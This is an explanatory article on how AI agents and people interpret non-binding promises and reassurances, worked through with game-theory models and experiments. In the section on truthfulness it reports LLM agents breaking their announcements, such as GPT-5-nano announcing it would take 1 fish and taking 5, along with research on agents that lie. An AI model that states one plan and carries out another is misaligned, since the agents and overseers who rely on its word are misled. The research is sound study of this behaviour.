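# How reliably AI agents interpret ambiguous signals and non-binding reassurances from one another

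## What it means to read a signal reliably

Two AI agents are playing a game in which each must decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to cooperate. Before they decide, one tells the other, "I will cooperate." The message is not binding, and the receiver cannot check it. If the receiver believes it and cooperates, both agents may do well, but the receiver may also end up cooperating alone. If the receiver disbelieves a true message, both agents miss out on a possible gain.

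Researchers now study how well AI agents interpret such messages because agents built on language models increasingly deal with one another. As Shi, Zhang and colleagues note in *When Agents Lie* (2026), developers now combine models from different providers in one system, and these models may give the same announcement different weight. The messages include a promised move in a laboratory game, a seller's claim about its lowest price, and one state's assurance in a simulated crisis that a strike was an accident.

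### Kinds of signal

The *sender* of a signal knows something the *receiver* does not, and the receiver must act without knowing it. Here the hidden fact is usually what the sender intends to do.

In *Cheap Talk*, the economists Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe cheap talk as messages that are costless to send, nonbinding, unenforceable and unverifiable. They add that such talk can still change everyone's payoffs, because listeners respond to what they hear.

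A *costly signal* is an act or message whose cost differs between kinds of sender, so that sending it can reveal the sender's kind. The usual example is a warranty. A maker of sound goods will rarely have to honour it, while a maker of shoddy goods will have to pay out often, so the offer gives a buyer some evidence about the quality of the goods.

A *reassurance* is a signal meant to convince another agent that the sender does not intend to harm or exploit it. It can require little sacrifice, like a declaration of peaceful aims, or substantial sacrifice, like a withdrawal of troops. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) develops a theory of reassurances that require substantial sacrifice and applies it to Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's policy at the end of the Cold War.

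An *ambiguous signal* is a message or act that senders with different intentions could each plausibly have produced. A clearly worded message can still be ambiguous. If agents say "I will cooperate" whether or not they mean to, the receiver learns little from it. Acts can be ambiguous too. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of games in which a program reverses the choices of certain agents before the others see them. The other agents are not told about this, so when they see a refusal to cooperate, they cannot tell whether the agent chose it.

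### Two kinds of agent

Some of the agents in this literature learn by trial and error. They begin without a language, with only a few symbols they can send, and training makes them more likely to repeat whatever preceded a high reward. Any symbol can acquire a meaning, but only if senders come to use it in particular situations and receivers come to respond to it. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant who says "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low, which works as long as the employer understands the code. A reward-trained receiver can therefore fail simply because it never learned what the symbol stands for.

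A *language-model agent* is a program in which a large language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text, reads the situation, writes messages and chooses actions. In the experiments in Lorè, Zhu and Heydari's *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), two agents each write one sentence, both sentences are revealed together, and each agent then picks one of two actions. The prompts in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) allow only a single word and describe it to the agent as non-binding cheap talk. Because these agents use English words with their ordinary meanings, the difficulty is in judging whether to believe a message rather than in understanding it. Developers also use rewards to train language models, so the two kinds of agent are distinguished here by where their messages get their meaning.

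### Two games

Two games recur in this research. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, each player gains by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the *Stag Hunt*, both players do best by cooperating, but cooperating alone is worse than playing safe. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Lorè and colleagues use the same four payoffs, 5, 3, 1 and 0, in both games and change only which outcome earns which payoff.

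| Own choice | Partner's choice | Own payoff, Prisoner's Dilemma | Own payoff, Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 5 |
| Defect (play safe) | Cooperate | 5 | 3 |
| Defect (play safe) | Defect (play safe) | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect (play safe) | 0 | 0 |

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A player who cares only about its own payoff should defect whatever it believes about its partner, so no message about the partner's intentions can change its best choice. Repeated play is different because a player's choice can affect what its partner does later.

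In the Stag Hunt, an agent's best choice depends on the probability *p* it assigns to its partner cooperating. Cooperating earns 5*p* on average, while playing safe earns 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Cooperating therefore earns more on average when *p* is above one third.

This cutoff applies only to these payoffs and to a game with one partner. The single-word prompts come from a four-player version in which a stag hunter earns 10 if all four hunt the stag and 0 otherwise, while a hare hunter always earns 3. An agent in that game should hunt the stag only if the chance that all three others will too exceeds 30%. If the others decide independently, each must be about 67% likely to cooperate. A promise that is reliable enough to act on with one partner can therefore be too weak when three partners must all keep it.

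### What a message should do to belief

A receiver interprets a signal reliably when its belief after the signal matches how often senders of that signal act as it says, and when it acts on that belief. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the belief it should hold. It needs three quantities: the chance of cooperation before any message, how often cooperators send the message, and how often defectors send it. Then

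chance of cooperation after the message = (prior chance × rate among cooperators) ÷ (overall rate at which senders send the message).

Suppose that 20 of every 100 possible partners will cooperate and 80 will defect, and that 95% of cooperators and 90% of defectors send the message "I will cooperate". Defectors have a motive to send it in the Stag Hunt above, where an agent that plays safe earns 3 if its partner cooperates but only 1 if its partner also plays safe. The receiver will then get the message from 19 cooperators and 72 defectors. Only 19 of these 91 senders, or about 21%, will cooperate, so the message should raise the receiver's estimate of the chance of cooperation by less than one percentage point.

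If defectors send the message only 20% of the time, 16 of them send it, along with the same 19 cooperators, so cooperators make up about 54% of the senders (19 of 35). The message's wording and how often cooperators send it are the same in both cases, so the difference in the percentage comes entirely from how often defectors send it.

A receiver should cooperate when the chance that the sender will cooperate is above one third, and play safe otherwise. If that chance is 20% before the message arrives, the message should change the receiver's choice only if cooperators are at least twice as likely as defectors to send it. If cooperators send it 95% of the time, defectors must send it no more than 47.5% of the time.

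*Signaling Games* (2007) defines a *pooling* equilibrium as one in which every type of sender sends the same signal. The receiver's belief should then stay at 20%. In a *separating* equilibrium, different types send different signals, so the signal reveals the sender's type. The case in which defectors send the message 90% of the time falls between these extremes, very close to pooling.

An agent rarely knows these rates and has to estimate them from the game's incentives, earlier rounds or what it learned about promises in training. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, an experiment on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken, compares subjects who receive messages with subjects who observe a partner's previous action. An agent in a repeated game often has both kinds of evidence and must combine them to read a signal reliably. A researcher with the logs of many games can instead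 count how often senders of a message kept to it, and use that count to judge whether a belief was warranted.

### Truthfulness, belief and action

Experiments can measure whether the sender is truthful, what the receiver says it believes, and how the receiver acts. These can easily diverge, so a result about one can't be assumed to hold for the others.

Researchers measure truthfulness by comparing an agent's *announcement*, its public statement of the action it will take in the current round, with the action it then takes. A mismatch is called *commitment breaking*, and where actions are amounts, the difference is the *signal–action gap*. In one case from *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, announced that it would take 1 fish from a shared lake and took 5, a gap of 4 fish. The reasoning it gave was about whether the lake would collapse and did not mention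 the announcement. Such a gap proves that the announcement was false, but not that the agent set out to deceive.

Shi and colleagues try to infer intentions more accurately by having each agent write a private plan before it makes its announcement. This lets them distinguish an agent that planned to break its word from one that announced its plan honestly and later changed course. They warn that the plan is also model-generated text and may not reflect the process that produces the action. The receiver's main concern is whether the action matches the announcement, since a sincere promise that the sender later abandons harms a partner just as much as a lie.

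The receiver's belief is harder to measure. An experimenter can ask for a probability or, as Shi and colleagues do, for a trust score from 1 to 5 after each round. A score of 1 means the agent will definitely defect or lie, and higher scores go to agents that follow through. This scale mixes two judgements, whether an agent will cooperate and whether it tells the truth. An agent that announces it will defect, and then does, has told the truth, so a partner could fairly give it a 5 and still expect no cooperation from it. A trust score is also not a probability, so it cannot be compared directly with a figure such as 54%. As with private plans, a language model may write down a belief that plays no part in its choice.

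An observer cannot reliably infer what a receiver believes from what it does. An agent may cooperate whatever it hears, perhaps because its training favours cooperative answers, in which case its cooperation after a promise does not show whether it believed the promise. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent may believe its partner completely and still defect. Even an agent that follows the Stag Hunt calculation exactly makes the same move whether its belief is 35% or 99%, because the move depends only on whether the belief is above one third.

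Measures based on actions have the same weakness. Shi and colleagues record "announcement compliance", which is whether one agent's action matches what another agent announced. An agent that always defects will count as compliant whenever its partner announces defection. Liu and colleagues estimate from the public record how likely cooperation is, calculate how likely it must be for cooperating to be the better choice, and check whether the agent chose accordingly. They state that a match does not show that the agent made this estimate, held such a belief or followed Bayes' rule. Their comparison supports this caution, since three different ways of forming the estimate matched the agents' choices about equally well.

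A better test changes only the message. Lorè and colleagues, for example, replay the same decision with the partner's real message, with unrelated text and with no message. Whether the choice changes shows whether the message influenced it. Judging whether the message had the right amount of influence also requires the senders' record.

### Credulity and undue distrust

A receiver can give a message more weight than its senders' behaviour warrants, which is *credulity*, or less, which is *undue distrust*. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) find both tendencies in the research on human receivers and call the second overcautiousness.

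The same way of reading signals can be right for some senders and wrong for others. The table below shows the receiver's average payoff per round in the Stag Hunt example under three simple rules, assuming the sender's action does not depend on the receiver's.

| Receiver's rule | Defectors send the message 90% of the time | Defectors send the message 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always play safe | 1.40 | 1.40 |
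| Cooperate only after the message | 1.06 | 1.62 |
| Always cooperate | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When nearly every defector makes the promise, believing it earns 0.34 less per round than playing safe throughout. When few defectors make it, ignoring it loses 0.22 per round. If every sender in an experiment lies, the most suspicious agent will look like the best reader of signals, and if every sender is honest, the most gullible one will.

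Single outcomes are a poor guide to either error. A receiver that believes the other agent is 54% likely to cooperate should cooperate too, but it will still end up cooperating alone in 16 of every 35 cases. A refusal to cooperate is also not always a misreading. Lore and Heydari list risk aversion among the causes of overcautiousness, but a receiver that puts the chance at 54% and plays safe because it cannot tolerate a payoff of 0 has understood the message correctly. An experimenter who recorded only its choice could not distinguish it from a receiver that disbelieved the promise.

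## When costless messages deserve belief

A receiver with no record of a sender's past promises can still consider what the sender would gain from being believed. Game theorists study this by looking for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. In an equilibrium, the receiver understands the sender's strategy and uses it to interpret each message. How much the receiver should believe then depends on how much information a self-interested sender's messages can carry.

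### A sender with a reason to exaggerate

The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In its simplest version, a sender observes a state *t*, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and sends a costless message. After reading it, the receiver chooses a number *a* as its action. The receiver wants *a* to equal *t*, while the sender wants it to equal *t* + *b*, where the bias *b* is a positive amount that both players know. Each player's loss is the square of the distance between *a* and its ideal action.

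Farrell and Rabin use the example of a job applicant to illustrate the problem. She wants the employer to overestimate her ability somewhat, because more capable people earn more, but not so much that she ends up in a job she can't do.

Exact reports cannot be credible in this game. Suppose the sender wants the receiver's action to be 0.05 above the true value (*b* = 0.05). If the receiver takes every number literally, a sender who observes 0.40 will report 0.45. If the receiver learns to subtract 0.05, the sender will report 0.50, and any larger fixed discount will lead the sender to inflate the report further. Vague reports can be credible. If the receiver will only ever take one of a few actions, the next action up may be so high that the sender prefers to tell the truth.

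Suppose each message reveals only which of several intervals between 0 and 1 contains the state. The receiver's best action is the midpoint of that interval. A sender whose state lies on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages, or senders just to one side would send the wrong one. Its ideal action must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the boundary is at *t* and the lower and upper intervals have widths *w* and *v*, the midpoints are *t* − *w*/2 and *t* + *v*/2, and the point halfway between them is *t* + (*v* − *w*)/4. Setting this equal to the sender's ideal action, *t* + *b*, gives *v* = *w* + 4*b*, so each interval must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias.

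With a bias of 0.05, each interval is 0.2 wider than the last. Three intervals have widths *w*, *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4, which add up to 1 when *w* is about 0.133. The cut points are then 0.133 and 0.467, and the receiver's three actions are 0.067, 0.300 and 0.733. Four intervals would not fit, because the extra widths alone would come to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. The sender's indifference holds at both cut points:

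| State | Sender's ideal action | Action after the lower message | Action after the higher message | Distance from the ideal to either action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.133 | 0.183 | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.117 |
| 0.467 | 0.517 | 0.300 | 0.733 | 0.217 |

A sender who observes 0.10 would like an action of 0.15. The low message leads to an action of 0.067 and the middle message to 0.300. Because 0.067 is closer to 0.15, the sender reports that the state is low. The highest message covers more than half the range of possible states, so a claim in the direction of the sender's bias gives the receiver less information than a claim against it.

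In general, *N* messages are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. The table shows the most informative equilibrium for several biases.

| Bias | Most messages possible | Cut points | Receiver's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.125 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.036 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

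Once the bias reaches 0.25, no two messages can carry different meanings, and the receiver should choose 0.5 whatever it hears. The sender's average loss is always the receiver's average squared error plus *b*², so losing information raises both players' losses by the same amount. A sender with a large bias would gain if it could bind itself to tell the truth, but it cannot do so through cheap talk.

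### Why babbling is always possible

In a *babbling* equilibrium, messages carry no information and receivers ignore them. Every cheap-talk game has one, including those where the players want exactly the same thing. If the receiver ignores all messages, the sender loses nothing by sending noise, and if the sender sends noise, the receiver is right to ignore it. With a bias of 0.05, there is also an equilibrium with two messages and a cut point at 0.4. The model thus sets an upper limit on how much information messages can carry, but it does not show that players will reach that limit.

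Farrell and Rabin find babbling, in which messages convey no information, absurd when the players share a language and have no reason to lie. They argue that a listener starts from the usual meaning of the words and then asks why the speaker would want it to believe them. On this view, communication can fail because the listener doesn't believe the message, but not because it doesn't understand it. Their argument fits language-model agents better than agents that begin training with meaningless symbols.

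They also don't expect players always to share as much as their incentives permit. In one of their examples, an applicant knows which of two jobs needs doing. She earns 2 if the employer hires her for the right job, 1 for the wrong one and 3 as a manager who decides for herself. The employer earns 5, −2 and 3 respectively. In one equilibrium she reveals the right job before the employer hires her, but this requires the employer to interpret "I won't tell you" as naming one of the jobs. An employer who understands the refusal and thinks both jobs equally likely expects 1.5 from guessing and 3 from hiring her as manager, so she can earn 3 instead of 2 by keeping quiet.

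### Statements of intention

A promise is about something the sender has yet to do, whereas the sender's ability or the state of the world is already fixed when the sender speaks. The receiver's reaction to a promise may change whether the sender wants to keep it, so Farrell and Rabin apply two tests. A message is *self-signalling* if the sender wants the receiver to believe it when, and only when, it is true. It is *self-committing* if the sender has an incentive to carry it out when expecting the receiver to believe it.

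If a woman tells a colleague who wants to dine with her, "I'm off to Eatery 2", her message passes both tests. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, "I will cooperate" fails both. A sender that plans to defect still gains if its partner cooperates, so it wants its partner to believe the promise even when it is false. Defecting also gives the sender a higher payoff whatever its partner does, so it has no incentive to keep its word.

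In the Stag Hunt, a promise to cooperate is self-committing, because cooperating is the best reply to a partner that cooperates. But the promise fails the other test, because a sender that means to play safe also gains if its partner trusts it (3 instead of 1). A sender would therefore make the promise whether or not it meant to keep it. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). He concluded that an agreement on the efficient outcome "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, 2000).

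Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that talk will still do a good deal to help the hunters cooperate. One reason to agree is that the objection assumes the sender has decided to play safe before it speaks. A sender that is still undecided, and expects the receiver to believe it, has every reason to cooperate. Whether the receiver should believe the promise then depends on how many senders have already decided to play safe.

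Farrell and Rabin also consider a firm that tells its rival, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." This has the same weakness as the hunter's promise, since each firm wants its rival to cut output whatever it plans itself. Yet antitrust law discourages such talk, and they note that experimental evidence generally supports the concern behind the law. They report stronger evidence against the theory from experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the stakes are moderate, people behave as though each wants to cooperate if the other will, which turns the game into something like a Stag Hunt. This evidence suggests that a promise can matter even when it fails the formal tests, though some of its effect may come from people's dislike of letting each other down, which an artificial agent may not share.

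The size of the payoffs matters too. In the version that Farrell and Rabin discuss, a hunter earns 9 if both hunt stag, 8 for hunting rabbits while the other hunts stag, 7 if both hunt rabbits and 0 for hunting stag alone. Hunting stag is therefore better only if the other hunter is more than 87.5% likely to do the same. A *risk-dominant* choice is the better one when the partner is equally likely to choose either action, and a *payoff-dominant* outcome is the best one for everyone. *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility*, an earlier version of Charness's paper, notes that the game theorists Harsanyi and Selten used Aumann's example to illustrate the conflict between risk dominance and payoff dominance.

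There is no such conflict with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The cutoff is one third, so an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to cooperate or not should cooperate even without a message. Aumann's objection does not apply to the four-player version, because an agent that plans to hunt hare earns the same whatever the others do and so gains nothing by misleading them.

### Long conversations

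Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, prove that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has private information. The uninformed side's messages can help because the two sides can together produce a random result that neither controls.

Farrell and Rabin describe two people who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. Each says "odd" or "even" at the same moment, and they go to one event if the words match and to the other if they differ. If either person picks at random, the other cannot change the odds. The couple can therefore choose the event by chance, which neither could credibly arrange alone.

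Farrell and Rabin doubt that couples settle the matter this way and expect each person to argue for their favourite event. The two messages reinforce each other if they name the same event and cancel out if they don't. They cite a 1989 experiment on a similar game by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross, in which messages from both players were much less effective than messages from one. Many players announced actions that were neither self-signalling nor self-committing, apparently hoping for a better payoff than any equilibrium offered.

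### Building trust in order to spend it

Repeated play gives the receiver evidence that talk alone cannot provide. In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), a receiver must decide whether to trust a sender whose motives are uncertain, and the sender can become credible only by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. Even a hostile sender therefore has a reason to be honest, because the receiver will act on its later messages. At some point, however, that sender may do best to lie and use up the trust it has built.

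Uncertainty about motives is essential here. Suppose both players know that the sender is selfish and that the game will end after a fixed number of rounds. The sender has no reputation to protect in the last round, so the receiver ignores its message. The sender therefore gains nothing from honesty in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, note that formal analyses of finite games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, had failed to produce the reputations that economists observe informally. They reexamine one such game after adding a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs. When a receiver cannot rule out that the sender is trustworthy, a selfish sender can gain by acting trustworthy.

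How much a record of truthful messages should reassure the receiver depends on when hostile senders lie. Suppose 20 of every 100 senders always tell the truth and the other 80 are hostile. If hostile senders lie at random half the time, only 5 of them will tell the truth four times in a row, so 20 of the 25 senders with a clean record, or 80%, are honest. But if hostile senders tell the truth until an important fifth message, all 100 senders have a clean record after four messages, and the chance that a sender is honest is still 20%.

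Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, put people in this position. Each receiver faced the same sender for 20 periods, and the fifth period counted for more than the others. In every period the sender reported the state, the receiver stated a belief about it, and the receiver then learned whether the sender had lied. Some senders were people whose interests opposed the receiver's. The others were machines that always told the truth, according to an earlier version of the paper.

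About 25% of the time, hostile senders told the truth until the key period and then lied in it. This tactic earned more on average than any other strategy the researchers observed. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were no more cautious in the key period, which could be risky. If 20 of the 80 hostile senders above (25%) used this tactic and the other 60 had already lied, half of the 40 senders with a clean record would be about to lie.

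Ettinger and Jehiel can fit the results with a model in which three quarters of the subjects reason coarsely, roughly meaning that they judge how often senders lie overall without distinguishing important periods from ordinary ones. The receivers used evidence about the sender's past honesty as though the sender's incentives had stayed the same.

Reputation also deters only lies that someone can discover. In Tergiman and Villeval's *The Way People Lie in Markets* (2020), a laboratory study of a repeated investment game, investors could detect some lies afterwards, while others remained deniable. Allowing reputations to form made detectable lies less frequent, but not deniable ones. A clean record in such a market may mean only that the sender has kept to deniable lies.

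One response is to keep the early stakes small. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, model a relationship in which the sender's preferences are known but the receiver may secretly be biased. A biased receiver that acts on its bias reveals itself and gets no useful information afterwards, so it has a reason to behave well now if most of what matters is still to come. When the possible conflict is large, the stakes rise over time in the best equilibrium for both sides. The larger the conflict, the smaller the stakes start and the faster they grow. A biased receiver may still defect at any point, so the arrangement keeps information flowing but doesn't guarantee good faith.

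### How people compare with the theory

In these models, players lie whenever lying benefits them and expect others to do the same. Real people seem to lie less and to question one another less. Farrell and Rabin cite a 1995 bargaining experiment in which people who could talk gained more from trade than the theoretical maximum for selfish players.

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003, published in a journal in 2006), Cai and Wang measured the difference using a simplified Crawford–Sobel game. A computer drew a state of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed it to the sender, who could report one number or have the computer pick at random from several. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver's ideal action was the state, and the sender's was the state plus a gap of 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4, which both players knew. The subjects,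 mostly undergraduates in Los Angeles, never met the same partner twice, so they could not build a reputation.

Cai and Wang compared the results with the most informative equilibrium. The correlation between states and messages measures how much the senders revealed, and the correlation between messages and actions measures how much the receivers relied on the messages. Each cell below gives the predicted correlation, then the actual one.

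| Gap in preferences | State and message | Message and action | State and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.21 |

People followed the theory's main prediction, since both honesty and trust fell as the gap grew. But except where interests nearly coincided, senders revealed more than the equilibrium allows and receivers relied on messages more, a pattern that Cai and Wang call *overcommunication*. (At a gap of 1.2, the difference in reliance was too small to distinguish from chance.)

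With a gap of 4, babbling is the only equilibrium, and a receiver who ignores every message and always chooses 5 earns 71.59 points on average. The actual receivers averaged 65.84 points, so they would have done better by ignoring the messages and choosing 5. The senders averaged 36.89 points, compared with a predicted 29.46.

The messages still contained useful information. When senders with a gap of 4 reported "5", the state was 1 about 44% of the time and 5 only 29% of the time, and it averaged 3.25. A receiver who knew these frequencies would have chosen 3 and earned about 80 points on average after that message, compared with about 70 for taking it literally. The receivers were right to use the messages, but they did not correct enough for the senders' exaggeration. A receiver who followed the theory would have treated all the messages as noise and misread these senders. Equilibrium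 is therefore a poor standard for judging whether a receiver reads signals reliably when its partners do not play the equilibrium.

Some of Cai and Wang's senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed what they heard. At the next level of sophistication, senders reported the action they wanted and receivers subtracted the gap from each report. About 75% of the subjects fitted one of the types in this series. Subtracting the gap works well when the sender exaggerates but badly when the sender is honest, which helps to explain why actions tracked the state less closely than predicted at gaps of 1.2 and 2, even though senders revealed more.

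Experience did little to correct these mismatches. Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning in a 31-round session, although both players saw the true state after each round. Overcommunication also persisted when senders received only a noisy indication of the state, which counts against the idea that receivers were simply deferring to an expert. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found overcommunication again among Taiwanese subjects and, like Cai and Wang, could sort subjects into types by how many steps ahead they reasoned.

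## Ambiguous signals, costly reassurance and the price of checking

In Cai and Wang's experiment, every message reached the receiver exactly as the sender chose it. In other settings, messages get lost and actions fail to go as intended, so a receiver may have to judge whether a hostile move was deliberate. A wrong judgment can affect many later moves, because the partner then has to interpret the receiver's reaction.

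### How one misread move spreads

*Tit-for-tat* is a simple strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, have cooperated from the start, but B mistakes A's cooperation in round 3 for defection.

| Round | A's move | B's move | Payoffs (A, B) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
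| 3 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 | B misreads A's move |
| 4 | Cooperate | Defect | 0, 5 | B retaliates for a defection that never happened |
| 5 | Defect | Cooperate | 5, 0 | A retaliates for round 4 |
| 6 | Cooperate | Defect | 0, 5 | B retaliates for round 5 |
| 7 | Defect | Cooperate | 5, 0 | A retaliates for round 6 |

Neither player misreads anything after round 3, but the retaliation continues until another error occurs. Each player now averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. A second error is equally likely to restore cooperation or to start mutual defection, which lasts until a third error. In a long enough game, the players spend a quarter of their rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternating retaliation, for an average of 2.25. If errors are rarer, the players switch between these patterns less often, but the long-run average stays the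 same.

The philosopher Patrick Grim describes a 1992 study in which Nowak and Sigmund let strategies compete in a world with errors. The eventual winner was *generous tit-for-tat*, which nearly always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and still cooperates about one time in three after the other player defects.

This number follows from the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Let *q* be the probability that the generous player forgives a defection. A partner that defects once and then cooperates gains 2 in the first round, because it earns 5 instead of 3. In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, which leaves the partner with 0 instead of 3. The partner's expected loss is therefore 3(1 − *q*), which cancels the gain of 2 if *q* is at most one third. A partner that always defects earns an average of 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, per round, which exceeds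 3 only if *q* is above one half. One third is therefore the most forgiveness a player can offer without giving its partner a reason to defect, provided the game is long.

With this rule, a single misreading leads to two retaliations on average instead of an endless series. But the generous player earns only two thirds of a point per round against a partner that always defects, while plain tit-for-tat earns about 1.

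The figure of one third depends only on the payoffs, not on how likely a particular defection is to be an accident. Suppose 90 of every 100 partners always mean to cooperate but slip 10% of the time, and the other 10 always defect. The first round then produces, on average, 9 accidental defections and 10 deliberate ones, so the chance that a given defection was an accident is about 47%. If the same partner defects again in the second round, the chance that both were accidents falls to about 8%.

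*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) includes a test of retaliation in a game where each agent chooses a quantity. The profit formula implies that two agents earn the highest combined profit if each chooses 3.75. The experimenters set the opponent's quantity to 5.625, the most profitable reply to 3.75, and the language-model agent responded with 5. When they cut the opponent's quantity to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75.

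The researchers interpret the 5 as punishment, because it is slightly above the agent's most profitable reply. But 5 is also what each agent would choose if both cared only about their own profit in a single round, so the agent may have stopped cooperating. The opponent also cut its quantity well below the cooperative level, so the test does not show whether a return to 3.75 would have been enough.

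### The spiral model

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis describes how states can fall into a similar pattern. In his *spiral model*, one state arms to defend itself, but its rival sees the weapons as a threat and arms too. The first state knows it meant no harm and assumes its rival knows this as well, so it takes the rival's reaction as a sign of hostility.

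Unlike the tit-for-tat players, both states see correctly what the other has done, so better observation would not help them. They err by underestimating how often a peaceful state would do the same. Suppose 20 of every 100 rivals are aggressive and would certainly arm. If 80% of peaceful rivals would also arm, a rival that arms has about a 24% chance of being aggressive. A state that thinks only 10% of peaceful rivals would arm will put that chance at 71%.

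### Reassurance that costs something

A peaceful state could try to stop the spiral with an act that an aggressive state would not copy. Economic work on such signals goes back to Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which employers cannot observe workers' ability but can see their education. If studying is easier for able workers than for others, there can be a level of education that only able workers find worthwhile. Employers can then infer ability from education, even if it teaches nothing useful.

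A reassurance can work in the same way, but only if the benefit of winning the receiver's trust exceeds the signal's cost for a benign sender and falls short of it for an exploitative one.

In the Stag Hunt, a sender that the receiver distrusts earns 1, because both play safe. A trusted sender earns 5 if it is benign and cooperates, a gain of 4, and 3 if it is exploitative and plays safe, a gain of 2. Suppose the sender can make a concession that lowers its payoff by 1 if it is benign and by 4 if it is exploitative. For example, a state might give up its river-crossing equipment, which matters more to a state that plans to invade. The table compares this concession with three others, each of which lowers both kinds of sender's payoffs by the same amount.

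| Cost to benign sender | Cost to exploitative sender | Benign sender's net gain | Exploitative sender's net gain | Who would pay to be believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | −2 | Benign only |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Both |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 | Benign only |
| 5 | 5 | −1 | −3 | Neither |

A concession that lowers either kind of sender's payoff by 1 fails as a signal because both kinds would make it. If 20 of every 100 senders are benign, the receiver still puts the chance that a sender is benign at 20%. This is below the cutoff of one third, so the receiver plays safe. Neither kind of sender then has a reason to make the concession. A concession that lowers either kind's payoff by 3 works because the benign sender has more to gain from trust.

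In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an exploitative sender gains more from being trusted than a cooperative one. Compared with mutual defection, trust is worth 2 to a sender that then cooperates (3 instead of 1) and 4 to one that then defects (5 instead of 1). If the signal costs both the same, the cooperative sender will be the first to stop sending it as the cost rises.

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make signals costly. They can *sink costs* by incurring them in advance, for instance by mobilising troops, or *tie hands* by creating a cost for failing to follow through, such as punishment by voters.

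A sender can tie its hands simply by posting a deposit that it loses if it defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, any deposit above 2 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does. If the partner cooperates, the sender earns 3 by cooperating and less than 3 by defecting. If the partner defects, the sender earns 0 by cooperating and less than −1 by defecting. A promise backed by such a deposit is therefore credible.

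In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon is puzzled that the reasoning that prevents bluffing in the model does not seem to work in all real cases.

According to Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), Kydd's theory of reassurance shows that benign actors can set themselves apart when trustworthy actors are more willing to take risks for peace. The paper adds misperception in a model where an older member of one group repeatedly meets a younger member of another. The older member has a single, possibly mistaken memory from its own youth of how its opponent behaved then, and it can send a costly private reassurance.

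If the reassurance requires too little sacrifice, hostile senders copy it, and if it requires too much, nobody sends it. Between these extremes, peaceful senders sometimes send it after an alarming experience, and hostile senders copy them just often enough to leave the receiver undecided. If the receiver must be two thirds sure that the sender is peaceful before it holds back from conflict, one in three reassurances will come from a hostile sender.

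These reassurances make conflict between peaceful groups less likely to begin, but they do not shorten a conflict that has already started. Such a conflict ends only when someone mistakes a hostile act for a peaceful one, which takes 20 encounters on average if 5% of perceptions are wrong. If the messages can leak, a reassurance may lead to permanent distrust if it fails and permanent peace if it succeeds.

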